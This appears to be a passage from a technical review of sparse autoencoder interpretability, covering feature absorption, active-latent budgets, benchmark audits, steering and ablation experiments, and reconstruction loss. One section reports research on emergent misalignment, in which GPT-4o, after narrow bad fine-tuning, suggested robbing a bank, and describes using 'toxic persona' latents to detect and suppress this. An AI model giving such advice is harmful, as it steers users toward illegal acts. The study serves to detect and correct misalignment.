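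David Chanin and colleagues, who first described absorption in 2024, measured it partly by ablation. That works only in early and middle layers, because the network later moves the spelling information to another token. SAEBench's measure works in every layer, and it shows that absorption varies greatly between types of SAE. ReLU SAEs have the most and Matryoshka SAEs the least. A Matryoshka SAE's inner dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so if it contains a "starts with S" latent but no "snake" latent, the "starts with S" latent has to be active on "snake".

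Absorption increased with dictionary size in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It decreased when more latents were allowed to be active. The top-1 latent of a large ReLU SAE with few active latents is therefore particularly likely to hide a general property.

### Too small a budget mixes concepts

In the snake example, one concept always implies the other. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that much weaker correlations have a similar effect when an SAE has too few active latents.

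Their simplest case has two perpendicular concepts, each of length one when present, and an SAE with two latents of which only one can be active. The first concept occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur together in 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. In their proof, the second latent always has the direction of the second concept, and only the first latent can change. The last row of the table goes beyond the proof and lets the second latent change instead:

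| Dictionary | Error, first concept alone | Error, both concepts | Average error | Cosine similarity of the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent matches one concept | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| First latent halfway between the concepts | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| First latent 32° from the first concept | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Second latent halfway between the concepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

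The correct dictionary has the largest error, because with one active latent it has to leave out one of the concepts whenever both are present. Changing only the first latent can reduce the error to 0.15 at best. Changing only the second gives a perfect reconstruction, with one latent for the first concept alone and one for the combination. This is absorption again, since the second concept never occurs without the first. If the second concept also occurred alone, as often as each of the other two cases, no two latents could reconstruct all three cases perfectly. The dictionary with the 32° latent would then tie with its mirror image for the lowest error.

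Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also simulated five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other concepts took on some of a concept's direction if it tended to occur with them, and some of the opposite direction if it tended to occur without them. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore include a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction, because the two rarely occur together.

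A larger simulation had 50 concepts, with about 11 present at a time. With five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. With a single active latent, the trained SAE again reconstructed better than the correct dictionary, although its latents barely resembled the true concepts.

In these simulations, ranking SAEs by explained variance with few active features would therefore place a dictionary that mixes concepts above the correct one.

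Starting training with too few active latents and raising the number later did not fully correct the latents. In the 50-concept simulation, an SAE that went from two active latents to 11 still had many wrong directions, while one that went from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones. Having too many active latents also causes mixing, but many latents were still correct with 18 active, while all of them were affected with five.

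### Choosing the number of active latents

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. Latents that mix the same concepts have more similar directions, as the last column of the table shows. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the SAE's *n* latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

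In the 50-concept simulation, this average was lowest when the number of active latents matched the number of concepts present. For a language model, they propose training SAEs with a range of budgets and choosing one just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise sharply as the budget shrinks.

They tried this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with BatchTopK SAEs of 32,768 latents. The sharp rise began below about 200 active latents, and probing performance on the 113 datasets also peaked at around 200. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too few. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents make better probes, which is consistent with this conclusion.

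The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very small budgets harm latents in real models too, but weaker evidence for any exact budget. For one Gemma layer, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of budgets, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out budgets that are clearly too small. One budget may also not suit every latent in an SAE. With 750 active latents, some latents seemed to represent single concepts more cleanly than with 200, while others seemed more mixed. The right budget also depends on dictionary size, because an SAE with fewer latents has fewer concepts to represent.

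Larger budgets also have drawbacks. Fewer latents recur after retraining and, in Joh and Yu's document SAEs, a smaller share have dependable labels. The better labels at small budgets don't rule out mixing, because a label test checks only when a latent is active, not what its direction contains.

### Which benchmark scores hold up

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later tested whether the benchmark's metrics measure what they should. The audit reruns each metric on the same SAE to measure noise, tracks how scores change during training, and compares scores with the true answer on synthetic data containing 16,384 known concepts. It covers six metrics but not absorption.

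Two metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. The first tests whether ablating a few latents can remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier that should predict profession. The second tests whether ablating the latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the classifiers for other classes. When many latents were ablated, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. With ten ablated latents, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, and targeted probe perturbation scores were unrelated to how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

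Probing on the 113 datasets was the most reliable metric. If two SAEs are each scored once with one latent, a difference of 0.4 percentage points is meaningful on those datasets, while SAEBench's original five datasets require at least 3.5 points. Different SAE types score within a narrow range on the five noisier datasets, so small leads in one-latent probing mean little. Chanin also trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and a different variant had the highest one-latent score on the five datasets for each seed.

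The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found them best on five metrics, including the two that failed the audit. Matryoshka SAEs have a large lead in absorption, but that result has not been audited.

On the artificial data, SAEs with more accurate directions scored higher on one-latent probing. The rank correlation was 0.70 for concepts the SAEs had room to learn and, as it should be, near zero (0.01) for rarer concepts they did not have room for. But an SAE can score well without accurate directions when the probe uses more latents. Probes using 16 latents identified the learnable concepts with over 99% accuracy on almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In versions of the data where concepts occurred more often or varied more in strength, better SAEs also scored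 higher on concepts for which they had no latent, because the probe could use correlated latents.

In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma SAE so that each latent had another latent's direction. Five-latent probing accuracy on a subset of the original datasets was 85.7%, compared with 85.8% before, and the automated interpretation score stayed at 79.0%. Both tests use only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. A latent that is active on Italian texts can therefore pass both tests even if the direction it adds to the reconstruction has nothing to do with Italy.

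## Intervention experiments: whether the strongest latent drives the output

To find out whether a latent's direction affects what the network does next, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

### Three interventions

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $x - z_i d_i$ | Whether this output depends on latent *i* |
| Steering | $x + \alpha d_i$ | Whether adding the latent's direction pushes the output a particular way |
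| Replacement | $\hat{x}$ | Whether the active latents together preserve what later layers need |

Ablation changes the activation only where the latent is active, while steering can be applied to any input, often at strengths the latent never reaches on its own. In both, researchers usually keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that only latent *i* changes, whereas replacement discards that part.

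For a small edit, the effect of ablation follows from the gradient $g$, which is how fast an output score, such as the log-probability of a word, changes as the activation moves in each direction. Ablating latent *i* changes the score by about $-z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$. This change depends on both the latent's value and how sensitive the later layers are to its direction, and neither the value nor the explained variance measures that sensitivity.

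Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested Gemma 2 9B on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which the model assigns the completion "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. They ranked latents by how strongly their values were statistically associated with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd changed the activation only a quarter as much as ablating the first, but raised the probability to 40.3%, so the 23rd latent had been suppressing the correct answer.

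They picked this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests are consistent with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the score in 91–97% of cases where it had an effect. A linear probe was right in 17–35% of them. Some of the probe's failures result from its design, because it uses only the last token and predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there.

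Guo and colleagues also prove that observation alone generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose two latents always have equal values, $a = b$, in the available texts. The formulas $2a$, $2b$ and $a + b$ then give the same output on all of those texts. But when both values are 1, ablating the first latent lowers the output by 2, 0 or 1, respectively.

A large effect from intervening on a latent does not confirm that its label is correct. Ablation can break a cancellation between latents, as it does for those that jointly reconstruct PC1, and strong steering can push activations outside their normal range. Interventions can also work with arbitrary directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. SAEs with fixed random decoders scored 0.57–0.62, about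 as well as fully trained ones.

An intervention supports a latent's label only if it has the specific effect that the label predicts. This is easier to check when the effect is narrow. Gao and colleagues found that ablating one latent in GPT-2 effectively changed 10–14% of the scores for possible next tokens, compared with 60% for ablating one entry of the activation vector.

A small effect doesn't show that a label is wrong either. Most labels describe the input, and a network can represent something about the input that it doesn't need for the output being measured. Other latents may carry the same information, which is one possible reason why ablating fifteen name latents in GPT-2 hardly affected its accuracy. The effect can also depend on the context, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares a latent's effects across many inputs.

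### Latents that track the input and latents that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score these two roles separately. For each latent, they pass the decoder direction directly through the model's output layer and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list.

For the output score, they strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that then ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

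$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and subtract the value without the intervention.

They sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

Latent 9508 in layer 8, for example, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it did not produce text about its concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Latent 8827 in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Its input score is zero, so a label based on the words where it is most active could easily leave out its effect on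 the output.

The strongest latent may therefore need a different kind of label in different layers. It is more likely to reflect the token just read in an early layer and the next token in a late layer.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering. Without selection, each generated text contained an average of about 0.5–0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4. The test is partly circular, because the score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

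### How well single latents steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test. It takes 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of SAE latents and tests how well a method steers the model towards each concept while the model follows ordinary instructions. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

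The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows are from Arad and colleagues, who reran the SAE test with their own sample of instructions.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
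| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Rerun, latent with the concept as its label | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Choosing the latent that best detects a concept improved detection but did not make steering the model's output toward that concept more effective. Averaged over both models in the benchmark, the AUC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

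Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but much of it was already present in their own unfiltered rerun. Compared with that rerun, selecting latents multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by only 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. They show that some latents steer well and that researchers can identify them with little effort, but someone who needs a particular concept may find that its latent was excluded.

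Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) tested this by relabelling latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They computed the share of each post's tokens on which a latent is active, matched latents to tags by how well this share predicts the tag, and kept the 50 best matches per site. For several sites, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting.

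Jørgensen and Hansen also required a minimum output score, but dropping it made steering only modestly worse. A good match between latent and tag was mostly enough for steering to work, which seems to conflict with AxBench's result for latents chosen by detection. The results probably differ because AxBench uses a latent for every concept, however poor the best match is, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Their tags may also be easier targets, since prompting did better on them too. They chose the steering strength separately for each latent, as AxBench does for each concept.

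Sometimes no single latent is the right unit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering, and that latents with similar directions can be about as effective. One would expect this if the SAE has split a concept between several latents.

High explained variance doesn't guarantee good steering either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes an SAE with 32 active latents that explained 96.8% of the variance in a model of astronomical images. The researchers trained 15 SAEs and used the most selective latents of each to try to restore a prediction that had collapsed. On average, these latents restored it less well than the difference between average activations did, and principal components did better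 than even the best SAE. Results varied more between random seeds than the size of the effect being tested, so a single training run could have been misleading.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI researchers had more success when they used steering to choose the latents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studies why training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

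They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. They recorded each latent's average value on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked latents by the increase, averaged over nine misaligned models.
2. They took the 1,000 latents near the top of this ranking and steered the original GPT-4o with each.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers, with the strength adjusted so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
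4. They interpreted these ten from the texts on which they are most active and the tokens they promote.

The most effective latent ranked tenth by increase in activation. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. None of the nine latents that increased more made the final ten, which included latents ranked as low as 340th and 573rd. Examining only the latent that increased most would have missed the main cause.

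Subtracting the ten latents' directions from the misaligned models made those models behave better. This is stronger evidence than the finding that the latents cause misalignment, since the researchers selected them for causing it. The latents also had different effects. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors.

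Two of the ten latents are labeled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". The latents' effects are real, but these labels give no reason to expect misaligned answers.

The toxic persona latent also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was a relatively easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for, could grade it automatically and had models from before and after a short period of training.

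Later work supports the main finding. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most after the bad training and finds several helpful-assistant latents that are causally linked to good behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with single latents. This made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and reduced the rate of such answers in misaligned models to nearly normal. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of their effect on the output, instead of by change in activation.

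### Decomposing steering vectors

Researchers can also use an SAE to interpret a vector that already steers well. They usually get such a vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts without a behaviour from the average on prompts with it. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed that the SAE's decomposition of such a vector can be badly misleading.

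They used a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they gave the SAE a vector of zeros:

| Latent | Value for the steering vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Latent 4888 is the strongest in both cases, so its rank provides almost no information about corrigibility. Ordinary activations have a large constant part that is strongly negative along this latent's direction, and the encoder adds a bias of 86.2 to offset it. Subtracting one average activation from another removes the constant part, but the encoder still adds the bias. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because the constant part is still missing.

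A second problem is that a steering vector can contain negative amounts of a latent, but an SAE can't give any latent a negative value. Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The SAE may instead activate an unrelated latent that points the other way. Latents 14004 and 3517 have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so −1 times the direction of latent 14004 has a component of +0.82 along the direction of latent 3517. The SAE assigned zero to latent 14004, which was active on the prompts without corrigibility, and a positive value to latent 3517, which was rarely active on any of the prompts.

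Mayne and colleagues proposed running the SAE on each prompt's activation and then subtracting the latent values, but had not yet tested this. Every input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, the biases cancel, and the differences can be negative. However, each difference combines the errors of two reconstructions.

Newer methods avoid the mismatch in other ways. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a very small SAE on steering vectors themselves, without a decoder bias. Latent values still can't be negative, but the SAE can learn a separate direction for each side of a contrast if it needs both to reconstruct the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) builds a steering vector from a few latents instead of decomposing an existing one. It chooses the latents' values together, using an estimate of how far the model's output will be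 from the target texts. This estimate includes interactions between latents.

### Why a good reconstruction can damage predictions

Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction tests the latents together. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's next-token loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

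The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common measure called loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. This loss is usually so high that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If the original loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 scores 98.2%. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activation with its mean instead of zeros. If the mean gives a loss of 6, the same reconstruction scores 95.5%.

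The gap between explained variance and predictions can be much larger when few latents are active. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports both for SAEs trained on the middle layers of two Pythia models:

| Active latents | 70M model: explained | 70M model: loss increase | 410M model: explained | 410M model: loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.0% | 63% | 96.1% | 73% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 42% | 96.8% | 47% |
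| 32 | 89.1% | 27% | 97.4% | 28% |
| 64 | 92.2% | 16% | 97.9% | 19% |

In the larger model, going from 8 to 64 active latents adds less than two points of explained variance but cuts the loss increase from 73% to 19%. The differences between the two models are too uncertain to rely on. With 8 active latents, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for the larger model's loss increase runs from 60% to 91%.

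These SAEs were also undertrained, with only 10 million tokens each. In a separate run with eight active latents on the smaller model, five times as much training cut the loss increase from 66% to 33%, while explained variance rose only from 80.7% to 86.3%. Some of the damage in the table therefore comes from short training rather than from the small number of active latents.

The gap arises because the same error can affect explained variance and the model's predictions to different degrees. To a first approximation, replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ changes the loss by $g \cdot (\hat{x} - x)$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss. An error in a direction with little variance barely affects explained variance, but it can increase the loss a lot if the later layers are sensitive to that direction.

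In the middle layer of the 410M model, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for between 85% and 92% of the variance. This range follows from the value of $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ in the research log, 1.177, where $w_i$ is the share of variance along principal component *i*. The squared shares therefore add up to 0.85, and this sum can't be larger than $w_1$ or smaller than $w_1^2$. If the SAE with eight latents reconstructs PC1 perfectly, its 3.9% error is between a quarter and a half of the variance outside PC1.

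The log has no results for fewer than eight latents, but a single latent along PC1 could explain at least 85% of this layer's variance.

One remedy is to train the SAE partly to preserve the model's predictions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) briefly fine-tunes SAEs so that the model's predictions with the reconstruction match its original ones. It also notes that when researchers estimate how much each latent contributes to an output, the SAE's reconstruction error is often among the most important contributors. In such cases, the strongest latent may affect the output less than the error does.

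A reconstruction can give a low loss without being faithful, though. With 56 or more active latents, reconstructions from *ScopeSAE* (2026) gave a lower loss than the model's own activations. The method uses the next token as a target when it selects layers, and the paper considers whether access to the right answer could explain the result. Whatever the cause, the lower loss means that the replacement changed the model's predictions. Comparing the full predictions with the original ones would show this change as an error, even though the loss improved.
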